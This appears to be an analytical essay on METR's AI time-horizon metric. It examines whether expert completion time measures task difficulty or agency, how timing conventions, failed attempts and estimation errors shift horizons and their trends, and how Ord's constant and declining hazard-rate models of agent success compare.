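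One commenter argued that the hours an expert spends on a task roughly measure how much searching and learning it needs. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes time because a person has to search through possible plans, try some of them and learn from the results. The argument assumes that typing, reading and routine calculation take up little of the total time, and the commenter accepted that repetitive work such as shovelling doesn't meet this condition.

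Some researchers distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the time it takes a human. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents for long tasks, calls a task long-horizon if it requires many sequential decisions or actions. It treats the length of the tasks an agent can complete, in human time, as a separate measure of the agent's capability. On that view, premise 4 is a claim about how the two quantities are related in practice, and measuring how long experts take isn't enough to establish it.

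### Reading a score as human work

METR's unit is appealing because two hours of work is easier to picture than a score of 62% on a benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the general method "capability anchoring". Ability scores from item response theory have no natural unit, so researchers tie them to an outside quantity that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example. They contrast METR's approach with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score without an outside anchor. The index can draw on more data, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

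Anchoring to human time also lets forecasters pick meaningful landmarks, which scores on an index don't offer. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because that is around when new employees start to finish onboarding and become productive.

The direct reading can mislead, though. Epoch AI asked why, if AI could do hour-long tasks, people still wrote their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Part of the answer was that software tasks are a narrow sample and that a 50% success rate is too low for much real work. Epoch AI also listed emails its author had received and found that replying usually required information the AI didn't have, such as the author's schedule or what two people had said in an earlier conversation.

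METR similarly warns in its FAQ that its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelance contractor with little prior context could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project might do the same work much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes work one could hand to a skilled outsider with complete written instructions, and it doesn't mean that an AI system can take over a professional's working day.

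### Shannon, Amundsen and the common unit

The main objection in *The "Length" of "Horizons"* compares two achievements. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The author asks whether Amundsen's achievement was in any coherent sense three-fifths as hard, and argues that tasks can be difficult in many ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes vast physical energy, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is difficult for interpersonal reasons. The author doubts that years or hours can be a common unit for all of these.

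METR's formula predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of time, so it doesn't imply the essay's ratio, and "three-fifths as hard" has no meaning in it. For an agent with a five-year horizon and a slope of 1, the formula would predict a 50% chance of doing what Shannon did and a 62.5% chance of doing what Amundsen did. These predictions are hardly more believable than the ratio, because an agent might be excellent at mathematics but unable to cope with sea ice, and the formula can't represent that difference.

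The two achievements also show the limits of timing successful experts. This method would count Amundsen's three years in the Northwest Passage but not the earlier expeditions that failed, including Sir John Franklin's, in which he and all his men died. Nobody can repeat the discovery of information theory under the same conditions, because any expert who tried now would already know the answer. Expert time is best suited to tasks that several people can each do for the first time.

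One commenter on the essay defended METR by comparing the time horizon to scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers use more data and computation. No first-principles argument shows that lower prediction error should make a model better at such a wide range of tasks, but it does. On this view, METR's paper reports a robust trend, which is no less accurate because difficulty has many sources. The essay's author replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them than horizon trends, and that it is unclear how much even scaling laws can reveal about when AI will gain particular abilities.

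Filan drew a similar comparison with the history of the thermometer, from the book *Inventing Temperature*. To build a reliable scale, scientists needed something that was always at the same temperature, but they couldn't easily check whether anything was without a thermometer. Some early proposals, such as the hottest day of summer, were hopeless. Even boiling water varied, while the steam above it was much steadier, for reasons people understood only later. A scale can therefore be useful before anyone has a theory of what it measures, though the first one people try will probably need correcting.

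The reply from regularity seems sound for METR's software tasks, which show a trend. It can't justify a unit that covers all human achievement, because nobody has observed a regularity that includes both polar exploration and mathematics. METR doesn't claim there is one, and says in its FAQ that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that expert time needs correcting as a unit of difficulty even for software. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. METR assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of expert time and difficulty for AI, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement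 than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This gives some empirical support to Lewis's complaint about unequal units. It also suggests a remedy, which is to estimate the curve and allow for it. But Nguyen and Fithian assume that expert time means the same thing across tasks, which the Shannon and Amundsen example calls into question.

### Does a time horizon measure difficulty?

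METR's FAQ describes the time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task". Rein told AXRP that the idea was to "factor out the difficulty of problems" and look only at how long they take people with reasonable expertise. The two descriptions seem to contradict each other.

Kwa and colleagues at METR call completion time a proxy for difficulty, and other researchers have followed them. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, describes METR's human times as a proxy for task difficulty. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the average number of minutes experts need to solve it, on the grounds that this combines reasoning, planning and execution in one scale. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its computer tasks into easy, medium and hard for humans, with boundaries at 30 minutes and two hours.

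Both descriptions can be true if they concern different populations. Rein wants to remove difficulty for people in general, which depends heavily on how many of them have the expertise. The FAQ's description may concern difficulty for AI agents. Expert time could leave out how few people know calculus and still put tasks in roughly the order in which agents start to fail them. On that reading, the FAQ's description is an empirical claim that holds only on average, since Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models.

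The FAQ might also be using "difficulty" as a technical term for whatever replaces b in the formula. METR puts the logarithm of expert time there, so the description would then be true by definition, and Rein could still use the word in its everyday sense. But a definition isn't evidence that agents will find longer tasks harder.

The FAQ could also mean difficulty for people who already have the expertise. This reading fits Rein's idea that something remains once expertise is taken away, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's procedure, which discards those people's failures. This reading works only if experts fail more often at tasks that take them longer, as they did in METR's data. Epoch AI reports that people succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks and about half of one-hour tasks, although many of the failures had causes that wouldn't affect an AI system, such as boredom.

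The reading about different populations is the most plausible, and another of Nguyen and Fithian's findings supports it. They estimated each AI model's ability from its results, without converting the scores into time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the time horizons from a slightly modified version of METR's method. This suggests that METR's figures behave like general ability scores expressed in hours, and a scale of ability also measures the difficulty that each model can handle.

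### Price as a rival unit

Filan suggested another unit, the market price of getting someone to do the task. In the simplest case, this is the worker's hourly rate multiplied by the hours needed, so it reflects both expertise and time. If people who can multiply earn $20 an hour and people who can solve differential equations earn $60, the two-minute multiplication costs about 67 cents and the two-minute equation costs $2, even though both take an expert the same time.

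A task's price can also reflect how often people fail at it. A freelancer who is paid only for finished work and succeeds half the time has to charge twice as much per success as one who always succeeds to earn the same income. If tasks were rated by price, the failed attempts that METR leaves out would raise a task's rating.

Rein thought something like this could be reasonable and said METR had tried to estimate it by grouping tasks by expense, though he couldn't remember the details. He objected to it with the story about ten-digit multiplication. If machines acquire expertise easily, a unit that gives expertise extra weight will overstate how hard specialised tasks are for them. That is a good reason to prefer time for predicting what AI can do, provided machines do acquire expertise easily. It doesn't apply to estimating what the work is worth to a customer.

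Ranking tasks by price instead of time may make little difference across METR's whole range of tasks, which runs from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. Hourly rates for the people who do such work might differ by a factor of ten at most, so the ranking would depend mostly on time either way. Price would matter more when evaluators compare tasks of similar length, as in Filan's example.

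Price is weak as a lasting unit because rates differ between countries and change from year to year, and the price of a task falls sharply once machines can do it. Hardly anyone would now pay a person to multiply ten-digit numbers, though doing it by hand takes as long as it did in 1940. Researchers can still test price against AI results using SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance software jobs with their real payouts.

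Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of AI and human work in dollars. They valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4, and found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. Because they applied the same rate to every task, their human costs are expert times converted into dollars and don't account for differences in expertise.

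## Why expert time is hard to measure consistently

Two evaluators could accurately time competent people on the same task and get lengths that differ by a factor of ten if they recruited different experts, treated failed attempts differently, or disagreed about where the task begins and ends. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that other reasonable conventions about human times could change its results by a factor of more than 1.25. The choice of experts can have a much larger effect.

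### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues gave internal programming issues to AI models and outside contractors, and also recorded how long the code's own maintainers took on the same issues. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's. A grade of 1 meant the code was ready to use, 0.75 meant it was usable with small blemishes, and 0.25 meant someone had to make minor changes first.

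| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "no such file" error in a data pipeline | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change how a resampling procedure weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues. The low end is probably too low, because one contractor spent 113 minutes on a resampling issue and still hadn't produced code that the maintainers would accept.

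The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times reasonably well and the maintainers' times badly. Writing the comments was among the quickest jobs for the maintainers, yet the models failed it in all of about 30 runs. One of the models, o1, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With a slope of 1, METR's formula gives o1 an 89% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a 93-minute one. It failed all eight of its attempts, which is much less surprising if the task takes 93 minutes than if it takes five. Four comparisons are too few to establish a general ratio, but they show that two experts can take very different amounts of time on the same piece of work.

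### Context and skill

The maintainers were faster mainly because they had context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. A maintainer may have seen a similar bug before, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. The contractors had to work all this out, and often look up the tools, during the timed work.

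Like contractors, AI agents usually start a task without context, so contractor time is the fairer comparison for predicting whether an agent will succeed. A manager deciding whether to give a bug to an agent or to the maintainer needs to know how long the maintainer would take. At the pipeline error's ratio of 16 to 1, an agent with a horizon of 80 minutes in contractor time has a horizon of 5 minutes in maintainer time. That difference is four doublings, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

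METR designs its tasks to need little context, so missing context should matter less for them, but it probably still makes the human times longer. The skill of METR's contractors makes the times shorter. They have about five years of relevant experience, and Kwa and colleagues think they are much more skilled than the average software engineer. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Nobody has measured how much the effects of context and skill offset each other.

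In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's original data include more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which is not small for a study of this kind, but each task has only a few attempts. The complaint about peers is strongest where METR's staff timed themselves. Employees did all the timing for the 66 shortest tasks, with three or four attempts at each. METR's July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, relies on one person, Thomas Kwa, for two of its benchmarks. He timed himself on contest mathematics questions, getting 24 of 28 right, and estimated the times for coding problems from how long similar ones had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

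### Successful attempts and failed ones

METR's contractors often failed at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts, but they give the total number of attempts as 558 in one part of their paper and about 460 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. They excluded the failed attempts when calculating task lengths.

They did this partly because they had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grows with the time spent. They also thought many failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or the wrong expertise, and that the pay scheme had added to these failures. METR paid bonuses for success and for being faster than other contractors, so someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on to another.

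The choice can matter a lot. Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish it, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours.

| Method | Calculation | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 | 2 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of successes | (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 | 2.3 hours |
| Total time divided by successes | (1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 | 6.3 hours |

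The arithmetic and geometric means differ little in METR's data. METR says that using the arithmetic mean would make its averages about 25% longer. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few slow attempts affect it less and because it predicts AI performance better.

The third method uses the failures as evidence that the task can take more than six hours. It assumes a constant completion rate, meaning that anyone still working is as likely to finish in the next minute as they were in the first. If the rate is r per hour, the probability of the five results is proportional to r³e^(−19r), since there were three completions in 19 hours of work. This is highest when r = 3/19, which gives an average completion time of 19/3, or about 6.3 hours.

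Part of the gap between 2 and 6.3 hours arises because the first figure is a geometric mean and the second is an ordinary mean. For skewed data such as completion times, the geometric mean is usually close to the median. If the completion rate is constant, a mean of 6.3 hours implies a median of ln 2 × 6.3, or about 4.4 hours. Counting the failures therefore roughly doubles the typical time in this example.

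Whether to count the two people who stopped depends on why they did. If they didn't know the programming language, METR had chosen the wrong people, and we learn little about the task from their six hours. If they were competent but hadn't found the answer yet, leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues accept that their method biases task lengths downwards and therefore understates what the models can do. They expect the bias to be worst for longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

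Discarding failed attempts also means that wasted effort counts only if the person who wasted it goes on to succeed. If a programmer spends three hours on a wrong approach and then one hour on the right one, the task's length is four hours, but if she quits after three hours and a colleague starts with the right approach and finishes in one, the task's length is one hour. Research involves a lot of this wasted effort. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

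### Correcting for the success rate

METR did correct for failures on some benchmarks in its July 2025 study. METR defines the adjusted length as the expected total time if people drawn at random attempt a task one after another until someone succeeds. If a share p of people succeed, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so

adjusted length = average successful time + ((1 − p)/p) × average failed time

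In the example, p is 0.6, the average success takes 2.33 hours and the average failure takes 6 hours. The adjusted length is 2.33 + 0.67 × 6, or 6.3 hours, which equals the total time divided by the number of successes. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the formula reduces to the successful time divided by p. METR used this simpler version for the computer tasks in OSWorld. People completed 72.36% of them, so METR divided each task's time by 0.7236, which increased it by 38%.

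The correction can be much larger for hard problems. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, METR used people who score about 10 out of 15, roughly the top 250 in the country, as its reference population. It estimated that 98% of them would solve the first question but only 10% would solve the last. If failures take as long as successes, the correction multiplies the last question's measured length by ten. METR notes that choosing the very best contestants would have shortened the task lengths.

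METR didn't apply the correction to its own software tasks, again because it thought many of the failures were irrelevant to AI. It acknowledges that this may make the software horizons too low relative to those in other fields. A one-hour horizon on uncorrected software tasks is therefore not quite equivalent to a one-hour horizon on corrected mathematics problems.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted METR's curve to the contractors as if they were another AI model. This gave a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although one might expect about eight, since METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. By that standard, o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals whose times set the scale. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the contractors had incentives to quit.

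METR holds people and models to different standards when they give up early. It drops a contractor's abandoned attempt from the data but counts a model's as a failure. Giving up too early was the most common problem in the failed AI runs METR examined.

### One long task or many short ones

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one task. METR requires a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be "trivially split into independent pieces". It therefore treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task. The same rule applies to searching ten million words of text for a few facts, since many readers could each take a portion.

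Without this rule, anyone could create a 1,000-hour task by combining short ones, and an agent's horizon would depend on how the benchmark's designers grouped the work. But most large jobs are neither a set of unrelated problems nor a single chain of steps.

The time needed to translate a long novel depends on the quality the customer requires. Thirty translators could take a chapter each and finish in a thirtieth of the time, but the result would be poor unless they agreed on names, tone and how to handle recurring jokes. They could work independently if the customer only wanted to know the plot.

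The measured length can also depend on the expert's method, which the task instructions may not specify. Suppose an engineer has to find the best setting for a machine, and each test takes an hour. If she chooses 100 settings in advance, 100 engineers could test them at once, and METR's rule gives a length of one hour plus the time needed to compare the results. If she instead uses each result to choose the next setting, the tests have to run one after another. She might then need only 20 tests, but METR's rule would give a length of about 20 hours, even though this method takes less total work.

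The length of a large programming task also depends on how we count work that could be done in parallel. Say that one person needs 8 hours to design a program, 20 hours to write each of its ten components and 12 hours to fit them together, for a total of 220 hours. Once the design exists, ten people could write the components in parallel, and the team would finish in 8 + 20 + 12 = 40 hours. Splitting the work isn't trivial, because it requires a good design, so a literal reading of METR's rule puts the task's length at 220 hours. But METR's January note describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, which suggests a length of 40 hours, since only that much of the work has to happen in sequence.

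This ambiguity does little harm on METR's shorter tasks, since dividing an hour of debugging among several people would usually take longer than doing the work. It matters more as tasks get longer. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. An AI system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer as to which, because none of its tasks involve an extended exchange with a person.

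### Waiting and working

Even when the boundaries of a task are clear, evaluators have to decide which minutes to count. An engineer might spend 20 minutes preparing to train a model, wait six hours for the training to finish and spend 40 minutes studying the results. This takes seven hours by the clock, but she works for only one. If the time horizon is meant to express how much human labour an AI system can replace, the six hours should count only if she isn't free to do something else, for example because she has to watch the screen in case the program crashes.

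METR uses several conventions for timing people. On the shortest tasks, which take a person under a minute, employees used a special web application. METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. In the application, the clock started after employees had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. On the longer tasks, the clock also runs while people read the instructions.

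The third convention applies to RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. METR told people to get the best score they could in eight hours, so it gave each problem a length of eight hours. The threshold for success was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Here METR fixed the time and measured the quality of the work, so a problem would still count as eight hours long if someone reached the threshold in three. People could also use AI tools, which METR prohibited for the other long tasks, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would get.

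The five RE-Bench problems still in the collection have a surprisingly large effect on the measured horizon. In March, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using only its private tasks, which exclude all five, and the result fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop almost entirely to removing RE-Bench. It found no sign that the model had memorised the problems, and thinks Opus 4.6 is just very good at this kind of optimisation.

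### Tasks that take more than a day

Long tasks are expensive to time. If half of all attempts failed, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, METR would need 180 attempts to get three successes at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours. Those attempts would take 7,200 hours, almost three times all the timed work in its original paper. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used for an engineer's time, they would cost about $1 million.

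Researchers often estimate the lengths of long tasks instead of timing people on them. They may consult an expert, look at similar tasks that people have completed, or use the time someone took to check that the task worked. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the previous 14.

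METR has estimated how inaccurate task lengths are by comparing repeated timings of the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. In its March note, METR reports that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. More timings would help, because under METR's error model, the average of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length.

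Because of these errors, the tasks rated longest are likely to include many overestimates. An estimate of 24 hours puts a six-hour task among the longest in the collection, while an estimate of 1.5 hours puts it among many others in the middle. The errors therefore don't cancel out among the longest tasks, and a model that completes them gets too high a horizon.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to about 7 hours and 40 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile, and METR says it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the leading models. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few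 greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the high scores.

The collection also has too few tasks that the best models fail. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that its original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. Even the expanded collection had no tasks over 30 hours, less than half the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which was 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote, as quoted by Lee. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of estimates, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

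METR's November update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original collection, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix of the update to estimating difficulty and timing people. Longer tasks keep models from reaching the end of the scale, but they don't by themselves make the scale more accurate. If researchers tend to overestimate the time needed for tasks of about a week, adding more tasks with estimated times will repeat the error.

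### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change how quickly horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues show that such an error changes forecasts less than a twofold error in the doubling time. If horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, they reach one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

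The choice between geometric and arithmetic means probably affects mostly the level of the estimates rather than their long-run trend. The choice between timing contractors and timing maintainers would have the same effect if the ratio between their times were the same for tasks of every length. Random errors that are independent from task to task also have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task length by a random factor, based on the spread of their timings, and found that this barely changed their forecast.

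An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the trend. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software, are an example. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR later asked its contractors to attempt six of the fixes. The annotators expected four of them to take under 15 minutes each, but the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators expected the other two to take between one and four hours, and the contractors took two to three hours.

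Kwa and colleagues converted the annotators' ranges to typical times of 3.9 minutes for the easy group and 120 minutes for the hard one. The contractors' averages were 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. A model that progresses from the easy fixes to the hard ones therefore gains almost five doublings on the annotators' scale, but only two on the contractors'. This probably helps explain why Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days using SWE-bench Verified and the annotators' times, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Six fixes are too few to calculate a correction, but it is clear that the annotators' times overstate the gain.

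METR's long-run trend is less vulnerable to errors in expert time because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000 by METR's estimate, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, they would span about 12 doublings, and the trend's doubling time would be only 8% longer.

Over a single year, the same mistake matters much more. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, has one of 320 minutes, an increase of 2.4 doublings. If Opus 4.5's horizon were really 160 minutes, the increase would be 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 70% longer. In its January note, METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that the shortage of timed long tasks could distort its estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. Dropping failed attempts could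 cause the opposite error, since it makes long tasks look shorter and so might hide some of the progress.

The change to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much the recent trend can move. METR revised the human times of 26 tasks and added and removed others. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models, so that part of the trend couldn't change.

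## Does the number of actions track agency?

Rein hopes that expert time comes close to measuring agency, and his intuition is that longer tasks need more actions. This reasoning works only if tasks that need more actions also demand more agency. Judging whether they do requires a definition of agency that doesn't mention the number of actions.

### What researchers mean by agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification means that the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact means that it affects the world without a person in between, and goal-directedness means that it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning covers predictions over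 a long period and decisions that depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, follow up the references and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It takes more actions than the search engine, but their definition of agency isn't based on how many actions a system takes. Long-term planning is the only part of the definition with an obvious connection to the number of actions, and the criterion there is whether the decisions depend on one another.

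*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), generality and goal complexity. Goal complexity comes closest to Rein's idea. The paper compares a goal to a maze, which is more complex if the route has more steps, each junction has more choices, or the agent has to do several things in parallel. At the lowest level of the paper's scale, an agent pursues one goal fairly directly. Higher up, it breaks a goal into many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order. At the top, it can also interpret vague objectives and generate goals of its own.

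Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, uses five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent). The three lists differ, but all include pursuing goals, and none treats a large number of actions as agency in itself.

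Autonomy is the ability to work without human direction. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say they lack agency because they operate strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Lassiter and Bent, citing earlier work, note that designers can also change a system's autonomy without changing what it can do. Suppose a programming agent has to make 200 edits. It has much less autonomy if its owner must approve each one than if it can make them all unsupervised, but the task takes 200 edits either way.

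Persistence means continuing to pursue a goal. One scale in Lassiter and Bent's survey runs from abandoning a task immediately, through keeping at it for two or three steps, to maintaining a plan even when someone tries to disrupt it. An agent needs persistence to finish a long task, but it can also persist uselessly. The survey includes a "loop rate", which is one minus the number of different actions or states divided by the total number of actions. An agent that repeats the same five commands for 100 actions has a loop rate of 0.95. It is persistent and takes many actions, but it shows little agency because it doesn't adjust to what happens.

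### The case for counting actions

An agent that pursues a goal through many dependent steps has to choose early actions for what they make possible later. For example, an agent moving a company's email to a new provider has to create the new accounts before it redirects mail to them, or messages will bounce. As it copies old messages, it has to remember which mailboxes it has copied, notice when one is incomplete and work out whether to copy it again or change the plan. These difficulties can arise more often when a task has more steps, so the number of actions a task needs should indicate how much agency it demands.

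Longer tasks also have more possible plans. With three options at each step, there are about 59,000 ways to take ten steps and about 3.5 billion ways to take twenty. A commenter on *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argued that the role of intelligence in long tasks is to contain this combinatorial explosion. An agent can't try every plan, so it has to recognise which ones are worth pursuing.

This argument is about the number of actions a task needs, which can be very different from the number an agent takes. If an agent takes 300 actions to do a job that a competent person does in 30, the extra 270 are evidence of poor planning.

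Rein told AXRP that he expected the number of required actions to correlate with expert time, but he thought the number of actions was probably harder to estimate. He didn't claim METR had shown that either quantity measures agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the number of steps in a plan as a proxy for goal complexity. To make this concrete, they propose comparing the tasks an AI system can reliably perform with the human effort those tasks typically take, citing METR's paper. Rein uses the number of actions to explain what expert time might measure, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use human effort to measure the number of steps. Both ideas are reasonable, but they aren't independent evidence for each other.

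### A small risk at every step

A simple model makes the number of actions attractive as a measure. Suppose an agent gets each action right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n actions is then

P(success) = pⁿ

If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each action right, it completes 90% of 10-action tasks, about 50% of 69-action tasks and 5% of 300-action tasks. It can therefore look very capable on short questions and still fail most long tasks, the puzzle that interested Rein.

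In this model, small improvements in reliability make much longer tasks possible. If the agent halves its error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the length at which it succeeds half the time doubles from 69 actions to 138. At 0.1%, that length is 693 actions. Task length would therefore grow exponentially if the reliability of individual actions improved at a steady rate.

The model can also include recovery from errors. Suppose the agent still makes an error in 1% of its actions but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Then only 0.1% of its actions are fatal errors, so it again reaches 693 actions, if we ignore the extra work of the repairs. Noticing and repairing errors is part of agency, so an agent could manage longer tasks by becoming more agentic.

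But the agent could reach the same success rate by making a tenth as many errors, with no improvement in planning or recovery. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect longer tasks to fail more often, but a much weaker reason to think they fail because the agent lacks agency.

### Ord's half-life

Testing this model directly would require a count of the actions in each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used expert time in place of n. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of a fatal error in the next minute, given none so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

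P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the expert time and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 52 seconds.

The two models are equivalent if experts perform actions at a steady rate. With one action per minute and 99% reliability per action, the half-life is 69 minutes. But Ord didn't have to decide what an action is, which is a considerable advantage because the number of actions depends on how finely someone counts them. In his model, an hour of work carries the same total risk whether it is treated as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

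Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, even though his has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two. He took this as a hint that agents fail at longer tasks because those tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other collections of tasks.

Some evidence already indicated that the hazard rate might not be constant. Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Human success also fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard rate. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes than agents are.

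### Evidence for a declining hazard rate

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had concluded that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. He had seen a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles.

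The formula gives these success rates for agents with the same 50% horizon:

| | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Task as long as the horizon | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Humans (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

A lower k is better for very long tasks and worse for short ones. Ord concluded that there was still an important gap between how human and AI success declines.

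METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two are similar for tasks of middling length but differ greatly at the extremes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. He slightly favoured the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he thought the main lesson was that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

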